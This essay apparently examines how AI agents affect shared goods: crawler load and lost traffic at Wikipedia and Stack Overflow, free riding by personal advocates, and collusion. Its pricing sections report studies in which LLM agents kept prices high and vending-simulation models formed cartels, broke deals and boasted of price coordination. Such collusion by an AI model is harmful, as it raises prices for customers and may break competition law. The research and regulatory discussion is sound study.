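By spring 2025, the bandwidth Wikimedia used for images and other media had grown 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. A year later the Wikimedia Foundation was blocking or slowing around 30% of automated requests, about 1.5 billion a day, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Smaller sites have fewer defences. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source software projects are struggling with crawlers and can't realistically sue anyone.

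A site can ask crawlers to avoid certain pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore the file. Petrillo and Müller report that some do, and that some also get around limits on how fast they may download, but they don't estimate how many. Compliance is hard to measure because a crawler that ignores the file can pretend to be a person's browser. Wikimedia's 30% figure doesn't measure compliance with robots.txt, because it also covers breaches of other policies and leaves out bots that pass for human readers.

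### Do AI answers reduce visits?

The Pew Research Center studied 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. Search Engine Journal reports that users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary 1% of the time. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same rates for ordinary results and describes its data as observational. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, which might have led to few clicks even without a summary.

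For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension that hid Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, from a random group of them for two weeks. About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. In those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked on 0.38 ordinary results on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose Overview was hidden. The Overviews cut clicks by 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. People who saw Overviews didn't search more often and were no more satisfied with their searches.

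Google has said that Overviews direct people to a wider range of websites, and that total clicks from its search results were "relatively stable" in August 2025 compared with a year earlier. It published no exact numbers. It has also claimed that the remaining clicks are higher quality, but in the experiment, people who clicked through spent no more time on the sites they visited when Overviews were on than when they were off.

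Wikipedia's loss looks smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about half a million English articles with their German and French versions. Google switched Overviews on by default in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. By the end of 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles had fallen by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. An earlier version, which used page views instead, put the decline at about 15%. Google objects that the data combine all search engines. Yoganarasimhan replies that the other engines are too small to matter much and that the timing matches the introduction of Overviews.

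The two results conflict less than they seem to, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the United States. If 42% of those readers' searches triggered an Overview that cut clicks by 38%, Wikipedia would lose about 6% of its visits from search. The 42% figure is from 2026 and may be too high for 2024, but Google has since extended Overviews to more than 100 countries, so the loss today could well be larger.

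The Wikimedia Foundation estimated that human page views between March and August 2025 were about 8% lower than a year earlier. Its latest statement, *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026), says human readership is still declining but gives no figure. The Foundation improved its bot detection in March 2025 and again in June 2026, and each time it reclassified some supposed readers as bots. It deletes detailed logs for privacy, so it can't apply the new method to data more than 90 days old. Users told its researchers that search summaries and chatbots were the main reasons they didn't visit more often.

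Google's AI Overviews do not hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that Reddit communities received more comments after exposure to Overviews. Reddit has a data agreement with Google and is one of the sources Overviews cite most often.

### From fewer visitors to less knowledge

Some publishers have already lost a lot of traffic. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff as a result. Google's AI Overviews can't explain the whole decline, because they became standard in the United States only in the last of those three years. The article also reports that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website. That figure depends on estimates by the analytics company Similarweb,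 and *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) warns that such modelled traffic data can bias results.

Wikipedia carries no advertising, so losing readers would hurt it mainly by reducing the number of donors and editors. The Foundation said only that fewer volunteers "may" contribute, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Diff's *Wikipédia à l'heure des innovations numériques* (2026) explains that many of today's editors started as regular readers. This reasoning is plausible, but the data so far are limited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan didn't measure editing or donations. They cite a study in which articles similar to ChatGPT's answers lost more readers than other articles did after ChatGPT's launch. The evidence that people edited those articles less was weaker.

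Stack Overflow provides better evidence that people contribute less. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell relative to all of them. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on similar comparisons, that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in six months.

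Most of the missing questions seem to be easy ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified a sample of Python programming questions. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly on topics that Stack Overflow had already covered extensively. So the loss is less serious than it looks from the totals, because one more question about a common problem adds little. But the 2023 study found that readers voted for new posts about as often as before, so the site wasn't losing only duplicates and poor posts.

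Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found that users who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release, while users who had mostly asked questions posted more. The answers from this second group increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and the people who posted the questions accepted a smaller share of them.

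*Cognitive Commons* points out that programmers may be solving as many problems as before, but in private chats and company wikis. In that case the knowledge still exists but is no longer a public good. A solution in a private chat helps one person, and perhaps the AI company that stores the conversation, rather than everyone who would later have searched for it on Stack Overflow.

### Why a loyal advocate joins in

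Most crawlers collect material for companies rather than for individual users. But a personal advocate has the same reason to take information without giving anything back.

Suppose Hanna, the resident who was asked to pledge money for a flood wall, wants to know how to keep her cellar dry. An open encyclopedia has a good article that would take her five minutes to read. She values that time at €1, and her advocate can summarise the article in seconds. The encyclopedia receives €10 in donations per 1,000 visits, so it loses 1 cent on average if she doesn't visit. A loyal advocate should obviously give her the summary.

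If a million people do the same every month, they save time worth €1 million, and the encyclopedia loses €10,000. Making everyone visit the site would therefore be a very wasteful way to support it. It would be much better if each person paid 1 cent a month and kept the summary. Advocates could easily handle such tiny payments, but Hanna's cent won't decide whether the encyclopedia survives, so an advocate that cares only about her interests won't send it.

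An AI company that answers millions of such questions has more at stake, because it would lose a valuable source if the encyclopedia closed. This may be partly why some companies pay, though each would still prefer its competitors to pay instead.

### Permission and payment

The simplest remedy is to let sites refuse to have their pages used. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google may use their pages in Overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this will bring readers back. If ten sites publish the same fact and nine withdraw, Google can still take it from the tenth. Users will still see an Overview, and the nine will lose their citations, though this is a small loss because links inside Overviews produced only about 8% of clicks in the experiment. If nearly all good publishers withdrew together, the summaries would get worse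 and Google would have more reason to negotiate, but each publisher would rather let the others withdraw.

Sites could also charge. In a pay-per-crawl system, the server responds to a crawler with a price and sends the page only if the crawler's owner pays. Licensing standards let a site state its terms in a form that software can read. For example, the terms might let researchers copy a page for free but require AI companies to pay to train on it. Both approaches require the site to know whose crawler is requesting the page, and Petrillo and Müller note that anyone can pretend to be a particular bot. A site that can't recognise crawlers has to rely on their operators' honesty, as with robots.txt.

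Large sites can negotiate their own contracts, as Stack Overflow did with OpenAI in 2024. Agarwal and Sen expect small publishers to have too little bargaining power to do this, and large ones to become dependent on the companies that pay them. Payments also don't replace direct contact with readers, who might have subscribed or come back.

Collective licensing would help small publishers by letting one organisation negotiate for thousands of them and share out the money, much as music societies collect royalties for songwriters. The organisation's members would have to agree on how to divide the income. An AI company could buy similar material from publishers outside the organisation if they charged less.

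A levy would avoid the problems of identification and bargaining. A government could tax AI services and give the money to open sources of information without tracing which crawler copied which page. No AI company could leave the others to pay. But officials would have to decide who deserves the money, and a popular encyclopedia would probably make its case more easily than an obscure forum.

Court rulings could force AI companies to buy licences. In copyright cases, courts consider how far a copy replaces the original in the market. Agarwal and Sen think their evidence on lost clicks may be relevant, though they don't claim it shows that any particular use is illegal. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts, and Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone reuse its text if they credit it and follow the other terms. A court victory for publishers would therefore help newspapers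 more than Wikipedia.

Competition authorities could also act, because Google controls both the search results and the summary above them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the European Commission and the UK authority have both targeted Overviews. A regulator could require more prominent links to sources, or make Google place the summary lower on the page. In the experiment, Overviews at the very top caused most of the loss of clicks, so moving them might help. Users were no less satisfied without Overviews, so they might lose little from the change. But neither remedy would affect an advocate that reads the sources itself and never shows its principal a page of search results.

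### Who gets shut out

Charging for access turns open information into a club good and, as with the digital archive earlier, shuts out people whom the site could have served for almost nothing. Suppose every page costs a tenth of a cent. Hanna's advocate can read 20 pages for 2 cents. A student who wants to study 5 million pages would have to pay €5,000, a trivial amount for a large AI company. Archives, volunteer projects and new AI developers would have the same difficulty, so the fee might protect large AI companies from competition.

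Wikimedia has tried to avoid this. Petrillo and Müller write that putting Wikipedia behind a wall would go against its mission, but that its infrastructure is not free. The Foundation therefore sells companies fast, reliable access to large amounts of data under contract, through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Its customers include Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. The articles stay free for everyone, including these companies.

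Wikimedia keeps the public good open and sells faster access as a club good. The free option limits what Wikimedia can charge, because a company that can manage with slower access doesn't have to pay. Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid service, had revenue of $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, and the Foundation caps Enterprise revenue at 30% of the Foundation's total. Stricter limits on free crawling would make the paid service more attractive, but they would also hurt small users unless Wikimedia could tell them apart from a large company's disguised crawlers.

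### Agents that crowd one another out

Agents can also overload services that people use to find one another. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market of customers looking for tradespeople. AI helped at first because it could work out what customers wanted from ordinary text better than a standard form could. But when every customer had an agent, tradespeople received five times as many requests. The share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and the market's total net benefit fell by 88%.

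On these figures, tradespeople who used to answer 48 out of 100 requests would answer 10 out of 500. If they had kept answering 48, the rate would have fallen to about 10%, not 2%. The extra messages therefore seem to have made them less productive as well as harder to reach. Each agent was still right to send its requests, just as applicants in the earlier job-market example were right to send more applications.

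Adding prices to the simulation recovered most of the loss, because an agent could then show how much its principal wanted the job done instead of contacting everyone. This gives some support to Krier's view that markets between agents can solve problems created by easy communication. However, the simulation used chosen costs and preferences, not measured ones. Prices also work well here because a tradesperson can ignore anyone who doesn't pay, whereas an open encyclopedia would have to give up some of its openness to do the same.

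### Publishing in return for reviewing

People can also contribute work in return for access. Scientific journals depend on researchers reviewing one another's papers, usually without pay. Reviewing is a kind of public good, and researchers gain more from publishing than from reviewing. Until now, the effort of writing papers has limited the demand for reviews. AI agents can produce papers much faster and lack a sense of professional duty to review any.

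*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, November 2026) proposes an "evaluate-to-publish" system for research by AI agents. An agent's operator earns credits when the agent writes an adequate review and spends them when it submits a paper. A paper that needs more evaluation requires more credits. If a typical paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, an operator that submits 1,000 papers has to supply 3,000 reviews. Everyone could still read the results for free, because the journal restricts only who may publish.

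The rule would be easy to evade if it applied to individual agents. Törnberg points out that operators can copy agents, replace them or change their identities, so a bad reputation doesn't follow an agent as it would a person. If each new agent could submit one paper before reviewing, an operator could create a new agent for every paper and never review. If new agents had to review first, honest newcomers would face a barrier. Törnberg therefore proposes holding a lasting human or organisational operator responsible for all its agents, and recording which model produced each contribution. An operator could still act through several companies, so the journal would have to check who owns them.

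Copying can also make reviews less reliable, because ten agents that run on the same model may all miss the same mistake. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. He also warns that operators could collude or earn credits for superficial reviews. He suggests reviewing the reviews, though someone has to do that work too.

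Törnberg runs an experimental journal, MoltJournal, that uses these rules, but he presents it as an illustration and reports no results from it. He proposes testing the idea by giving matched groups of agents the same research tasks under different rules, such as compulsory reviewing in one group and voluntary reviewing in another.

Open websites could try something similar by offering faster access to operators whose agents find errors or add missing sources. An advocate that has just read an article could suggest a correction with very little burden on its principal. But volunteers would have to check the suggestions. Kim and colleagues cite interviews with Wikipedia editors about newcomers whose AI-assisted edits were rejected for breaking the site's guidelines. If agents earned credit for every suggestion, they could overwhelm editors as they overwhelmed the simulated tradespeople. A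 site should therefore give credit only for changes its editors accept, and perhaps deduct some for those they reject.

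## When coordination becomes collusion against outsiders

Free riding sometimes benefits people outside the group. When competing sellers agree to keep prices high, each gains from the others' high prices even if it lowers its own, so the high price is a shared good for the sellers. A seller that quietly undercuts the rest free rides on their restraint, and its customers are better off. Whatever helps advocates overcome free riding, such as binding commitments or close monitoring, can therefore also help sellers run a cartel.

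### A price that nobody undercuts

Suppose two kiosks in a railway station sell the same sandwich, which costs them €2 to make. At a price of p euros, travellers buy 120 − 10p sandwiches a day. They all go to the cheaper kiosk, or half go to each if the prices are equal. A single owner of both kiosks would charge €7, sell 50 sandwiches a day and make a daily profit of €250.

If two rival kiosks both charge €7, each makes €125. But if one cuts its price to €6, it sells 60 sandwiches and makes €240, while the other makes nothing. So each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to €2.

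If each kiosk has an agent that matches any lower price before the next traveller arrives, a kiosk that cuts to €6 sells only 30 sandwiches and makes €120, so it does better by staying at €7. The agents haven't exchanged any messages, and a promise to match any lower price may even look like competition. But compared with a price of €2, travellers lose €375 a day. The kiosks gain €250 of this. The other €125 is lost because travellers no longer buy 50 sandwiches that they valued at more than the cost of making them.

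If the second kiosk takes a day to match the cut, the first gains €115 that day and then loses only €5 a day, so it takes another 23 days to lose what it gained. Owners who check prices once a day would therefore struggle to deter cuts by matching alone, but AI agents that check every second could do it.

### Pricing agents in the laboratory

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. The algorithms learned by trial and error to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods. But they needed long and expensive training, and competitors could exploit them, so it wasn't clear that companies would use them.

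Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

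Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the prompt that included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which included a reminder that lower prices sell more. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation. When the researchers reset a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices.

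However, high prices don't prove that anyone is enforcing them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. Only one of nine prompted pricing agents punished the cut. Several of the others seemed to misread the market, since changing only the currency unit moved their prices closer to or further from the competitive level.

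Training can produce agents that actually enforce high prices. A small model that practised against an undercutting rival learned to match its cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the resulting agent kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable. Very small cuts were still profitable, as they are for a kiosk whose rival responds late. Customers pay the same high price with or without enforcement, but without it a single seller with a competent agent could undercut the others and end the arrangement.

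How a company sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they set a new price every period using a full record that included their rival's prices. Agents that updated less often and worked from summaries moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another.

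Larger groups find it harder to keep prices up, as they do with other shared goods. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number of sellers, all using agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1:

| Number of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

With two sellers, the price increase fell from 22% to 7% when one had less access to the other's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly helped customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

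### Cartels by email

The agents in these experiments couldn't talk to each other, but those in a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, could. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to an account quoted in Reece (2026), the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. By giving up one cent a bottle, it could take customers from rivals that kept to the agreement.

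TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all the runs. At one point the model noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar deals. In other Andon Labs simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to a copy of the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

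These agents formed cartels quickly but were bad at maintaining them. Binding contracts could change that. In the market that Ng and Shen simulated, an agent that broke a contract automatically paid its partner twice the value of a traded unit. A similar penalty could have made a price of $2.14 unprofitable. Courts won't enforce an ordinary cartel's illegal agreement, but a self-executing program that held sellers' deposits could penalize violators without a court.

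### Monitoring and penalties

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model. The table shows the results for the prompt that led to higher prices:

| Remedy | Average price (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
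| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Deducting expected damages from profits | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Adding a third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

Seven runs are very few, and the penalty relied on knowing the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate. The third seller was also rather artificial, since it set random prices around the old competitive level.

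Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample in *Institutional AI*, with 90 runs for each set of rules. Pairs of firms decided how much of several goods to produce, and could collude by each specialising in a different good. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% when a program monitored the public results for signs of this and imposed penalties announced in advance. Banning collusion in the agents' prompts did not reliably reduce it. But Keppo and colleagues found that another model, GPT-5-mini, responded to an instruction to avoid collusion, so such bans may help with some models. Even so, a regulator shouldn't take a company's instructions to its agent as proof that the agent competes.

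### When no human asked for a cartel

A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, or "meeting of the minds", among competitors, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains. The two kiosks probably have no such agreement, because each agent only reacts to the other's public prices. The vending agents did agree in words, but no human told them to. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that it may be impossible to attribute intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. A court could instead treat the agent as its owner's tool, as US contract law does, so that the agent's agreement counts as the owner's. It is unclear whether courts will do so in competition cases.

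US prosecutors have focused on what people knew. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department outlined when pricing software could lead to criminal charges. Mondaq's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered algorithmic pricing tools* reports his view that using an algorithm to set prices isn't illegal in itself, but that competitors enter an agreement if they give private data to a shared algorithm knowing that it will influence one another's prices. A criminal case also requires intent, so prosecutors would examine human decisions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability*. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that courts haven't yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

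An owner who neither wanted nor knew about a cartel might therefore escape criminal charges. But agents leave records, and in an earlier vending test Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "my pricing coordination worked". An owner who read that and left the agent running would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

This still leaves the problem of agents that keep prices high without any agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes that agents pass a behavioural test before they may make market decisions. It argues that their written reasoning is not reliable evidence of collusion. The test could include a forced price cut like Tran and Yu's.

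### The residents' price

Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents resembles a cartel in that it replaces many separate sellers of consent with one. He describes it as a "digital union" that counterbalances the factory's wealth. Whether the union is fair depends on how it sets its "non-negotiable" price.

Suppose the factory's expansion would do €500,000 of harm a year to the residents, who have the right to refuse it. They don't know what the expansion is worth to the factory, only that any amount between zero and €2 million is equally likely.

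| Residents' price | Chance that the factory expands | Residents' average gain after the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No right to refuse | 100% | −€500,000 |
| €500,000 | 75% | €0 |
| €1.25 million | 37.5% | about €281,000 |

If the residents ask for €500,000, the factory expands only when its gain covers the harm. This is a fair counterweight to a polluter that would otherwise ignore them. But advocates that care only about the residents would ask for €1.25 million, the price that gives the residents the highest average gain. The coalition would then be acting as a monopoly over consent, and half of the worthwhile expansions would fail.

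People outside the coalition lose too. Suppose the expansion would also create jobs worth €300,000 a year more to workers in the next town than what they could earn elsewhere. The expansion is then worthwhile 90% of the time, so even a price of €500,000 blocks some good projects. The workers could in principle offer the residents money, if someone organised them before they knew who would get the jobs.

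Housing is a harder case. Krier accepts that homeowners who block new buildings gain a lot individually, while a large, unorganised public faces higher rents and longer commutes. He suggests that advocates could represent this public, and that other residents could bargain directly with those who refuse. But suppose a block of flats would lower rents by €2 a month for 50,000 tenants. Together they would save €100,000 a month, but each could free-ride by leaving the others to pay off the homeowners.

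### Whose agents coordinate better?

Easier coordination could widen inequality if companies are better at using it. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that a company's agents can share information and strategies freely, while individuals' agents serve people with different goals and may struggle to act together. Companies can also pay for more computing power. One person can sometimes outsmart a large company today because both rely on human brains, but Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to an expensive corporate one. He supports personal advocates, but thinks people also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

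Krier expects the opposite, because diffuse groups now find organising too expensive. He thinks a polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even if the harm in the favela is greater. The difference in organising costs partly supports him. If organising takes €20 worth of each party's time, it costs 10,000 residents €200,000 and three companies €60, so free coordination saves the residents far more.

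Even if organising is free, residents who have to pay a polluter to stop may still free-ride on one another. Three companies are less likely to do so, because a deal probably depends on each one's contribution. Giving residents a right to refuse the pollution would avoid their free-riding problem, but it may not protect poor people well. Krier concedes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash.

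Experiments could show how much unequal computing power matters in such bargains, but Kulveit reports that his group had to cut its work on this to almost nothing for lack of funding.

### Telling a fair coalition from a cartel

Competition law already allows some coordination. The EU treaty's Article 101(3) can exempt an agreement that improves production or distribution if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. US law exempts labour unions from much of its competition law. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets American farmers sell through a joint association, but the agriculture secretary can intervene if the association raises prices unduly. These laws may not cover residents who sell their consent to pollution, but they suggest some questions to ask about any coalition of advocates:

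| Agreement | Who bears the cost? | Can they join? | Does anyone represent them? | Is it visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents pledge money for a flood wall | The signers | Yes | They represent themselves | Yes |
| Residents charge a factory for pollution | The factory, and workers if it doesn't expand | No | The factory has an agent, the workers may not | Yes, if published |
| Homeowners refuse new flats | Tenants and would-be residents | No | Usually nobody | Perhaps |
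| Sellers agree on a minimum price | Customers | No | Nobody | No |

The most important factor is who bears the burden. If AI developers agreed to delay releases for testing, for example, their customers would wait longer but might also be safer. Open membership helps only if the people who bear the burden can join. A cartel that admits every seller is worse for customers than one that leaves out a few competitors.

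Tenants and workers are hard to admit as members because many don't yet know that the project would affect them. A public body could appoint an advocate for them and require the coalition to hear it before naming a price. The advocate would need some power, such as a right to ask a court or regulator to review the price. Otherwise, the homeowners could ignore the advocate.

The public should be able to see what a coalition has agreed and on whose behalf, but sellers who can see one another's prices immediately can catch anyone who undercuts their cartel. The November 2025 judgment in the US settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, bars the company from using detailed real-time pricing data, according to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*. A coalition of advocates could similarly publish its rules and its final price while keeping members' individual bids private.

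## Cooperative defaults in agents and regulation of principals

A town that wants its residents to pay for a flood wall can act on their AI advocates or on the residents themselves. AI developers could give advocates a cooperative default, so that they contribute to shared goods unless their principals object. Alternatively, the government could leave the advocates fully loyal and change their principals' incentives, for example by charging anyone who doesn't contribute. A loyal advocate would then contribute because that is best for its principal.

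### What developers already ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rules they want their models to follow. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks the company's model Claude to be useful to its users without harming third parties or society. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but doesn't break the safety codes that protect other people. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't represent their interests.

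Anthropic wants Claude almost never to lie to anyone it deals with, though Claude may withhold information. This honesty rule would matter in the courtyard lamp example, where Ana could save money by having her advocate understate what the lamp is worth to her. An advocate that followed the rule would have to report the true value or give no figure.

Free riding is harder to prevent with such rules because it requires no lie and usually no action. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to build weapons of mass destruction, restrict what Claude does, so Claude can always comply by doing nothing. OpenAI (2025) described the highest rules in the February 2025 version of its *Model Spec* as mostly prohibitive and told models to default to inaction when two of them conflict. In the October version, OpenAI also asks models to control side effects and stay within bounds. Hanna's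 advocate can ignore the flood pledge while staying within bounds and causing no side effects.

Neither company seems to have an explicit rule about small contributions to a large, diffuse harm. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm to users or others as one aim. One missing €50 pledge is hardly a serious harm, but 3,000 missing pledges would leave the town without a wall.

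Anthropic asks Claude to consider how many people a harm affects and how much difference Claude's own action makes. These factors conflict here, because a flood would affect the whole town but Hanna's signature has only about a 1% chance of deciding whether the town builds the wall. Anthropic also suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same request, since Claude's choices are more like policies than individual decisions. If 3,000 of the 10,000 residents had advocates based on Claude, a policy of declining would stop the wall. But Anthropic proposes this exercise mainly for requests that a few people might misuse. It also tells Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives, which presumably include how they spend €50.

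Anthropic comes closest to a rule about small contributions when it discusses illegitimate seizures of power. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that these have always needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. One soldier's refusal would rarely stop a coup, just as one person's contribution would rarely decide whether a flood wall gets built. A developer could extend this reasoning to flood walls, but people disagree much more about them than about coups.

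### Cars that protect the many

A developer that built in such a default might lose customers. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans about a similar problem for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

But people didn't want to buy such a car. When participants imagined riding with a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them at 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them. The median likelihood of buying was also lower for a car that the government required to minimise deaths (21) than for one without this requirement (59). Bonnefon and colleagues warned that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.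 Participants were judging rare, imaginary accidents, so actual buyers might care less.

Users of an advocate would notice the sacrifice more often. In the game with 100 people, an advocate that always contributes leaves its principal 9.5 units worse off every time. Krier expects the effort of switching providers to fall towards zero and thinks competition will be the main force that makes agents loyal. If he is right, the same competition will drive out cooperative defaults. The simulation by Willis and colleagues also suggests this, since few users in large groups ended up with collective strategies.

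A default could still survive if users would lose less by keeping it than by switching. Few people would change provider to save €2 a year. Others might stay because they approve of the default, as Hanna might if she knew that most of her neighbours had it too. But the people most likely to leave are those who want to free-ride, so over time the contributors would end up with one provider and the free riders with another.

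Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make this worse. A developer can train a model to contribute, but someone else can retrain a copy not to and release it. A default is therefore more secure in a service that the developer runs on its own computers, though it applies only to people who choose that service.

### Making the default compulsory

The obvious remedy is to require every provider to use the same default. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defend this approach for cars in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They argue that owners who chose their own settings would end up in a prisoner's dilemma, so a compulsory setting that minimises harm would be in everyone's interest.

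Suppose everyone has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being the passenger in a car that must either hit five pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger, and a five-in-a-million chance of being one of the pedestrians. Each person's annual risk of dying this way is five in a million if every car protects its passenger, but only one in a million if every car protects the larger number. Yet whatever other owners choose, an owner lowers her own risk by one in a million if she picks a car that protects her. Requiring all cars to protect the larger number removes this choice and leaves everyone safer than if all owners protected themselves.

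This argument depends on people facing similar risks. Someone who drives everywhere and never walks would be safer if all cars protected their passengers. Some people also object to any law that makes a person's own car sacrifice her. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) instead proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose how much weight the car gives to their own lives.

If an advocate spends money, requiring it to contribute would in effect be a tax that software collects. An ordinary tax would work better, because it would also reach people who have no advocate or who use a modified one. Compulsory defaults make more sense for small, frequent acts that are hard to tax. In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) give the example of self-driving cars that let other drivers merge when traffic law doesn't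 require it. A government could require manufacturers to program this behavior, though it couldn't tax every refusal to let someone merge.

### Agents that mirror the people around them

Hintze and Adami also tested whether agents that always cooperate would encourage people to do the same. They simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations. In each game, five participants could each put 1 unit into a fund, which the simulation multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among them. Players with higher scores left more copies of their strategy in the next generation. A player who contributes gets back r/5 units from her own contribution, so selfish players contribute only if r is at least 5.

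The researchers then replaced some of the other four players with AI agents. When the agents always cooperated, the fund received more money, but the human players were no more willing to contribute, because each still got back only r/5 of the unit she put in. When players could control the agents around them, they set the agents to contribute and gave nothing themselves.

Only agents that mirrored the player made a difference. If she contributed, so did they, and each of their units also paid her r/5. The table shows how large r must be before contributing is in her own interest:

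| Share of the others who are AI agents | Agents always cooperate | Agents mirror the player |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.67 |
| 75% | 5 | 1.25 |

By the same formula, a player in the game with 100 people should contribute if at least 19% of the others mirror her.

However, these agents mirror the person they are facing and aren't anyone's advocate. An advocate that instead mirrored its own principal's generosity would give nobody else a reason to contribute. The simulation also leaves out who pays for the agents' contributions. A real advocate would spend its principal's money, and the principal might not want it to match a stranger's contribution. And because the agents mirror only one player at a time, the model doesn't show what they should do when 70 people contribute and 30 don't.

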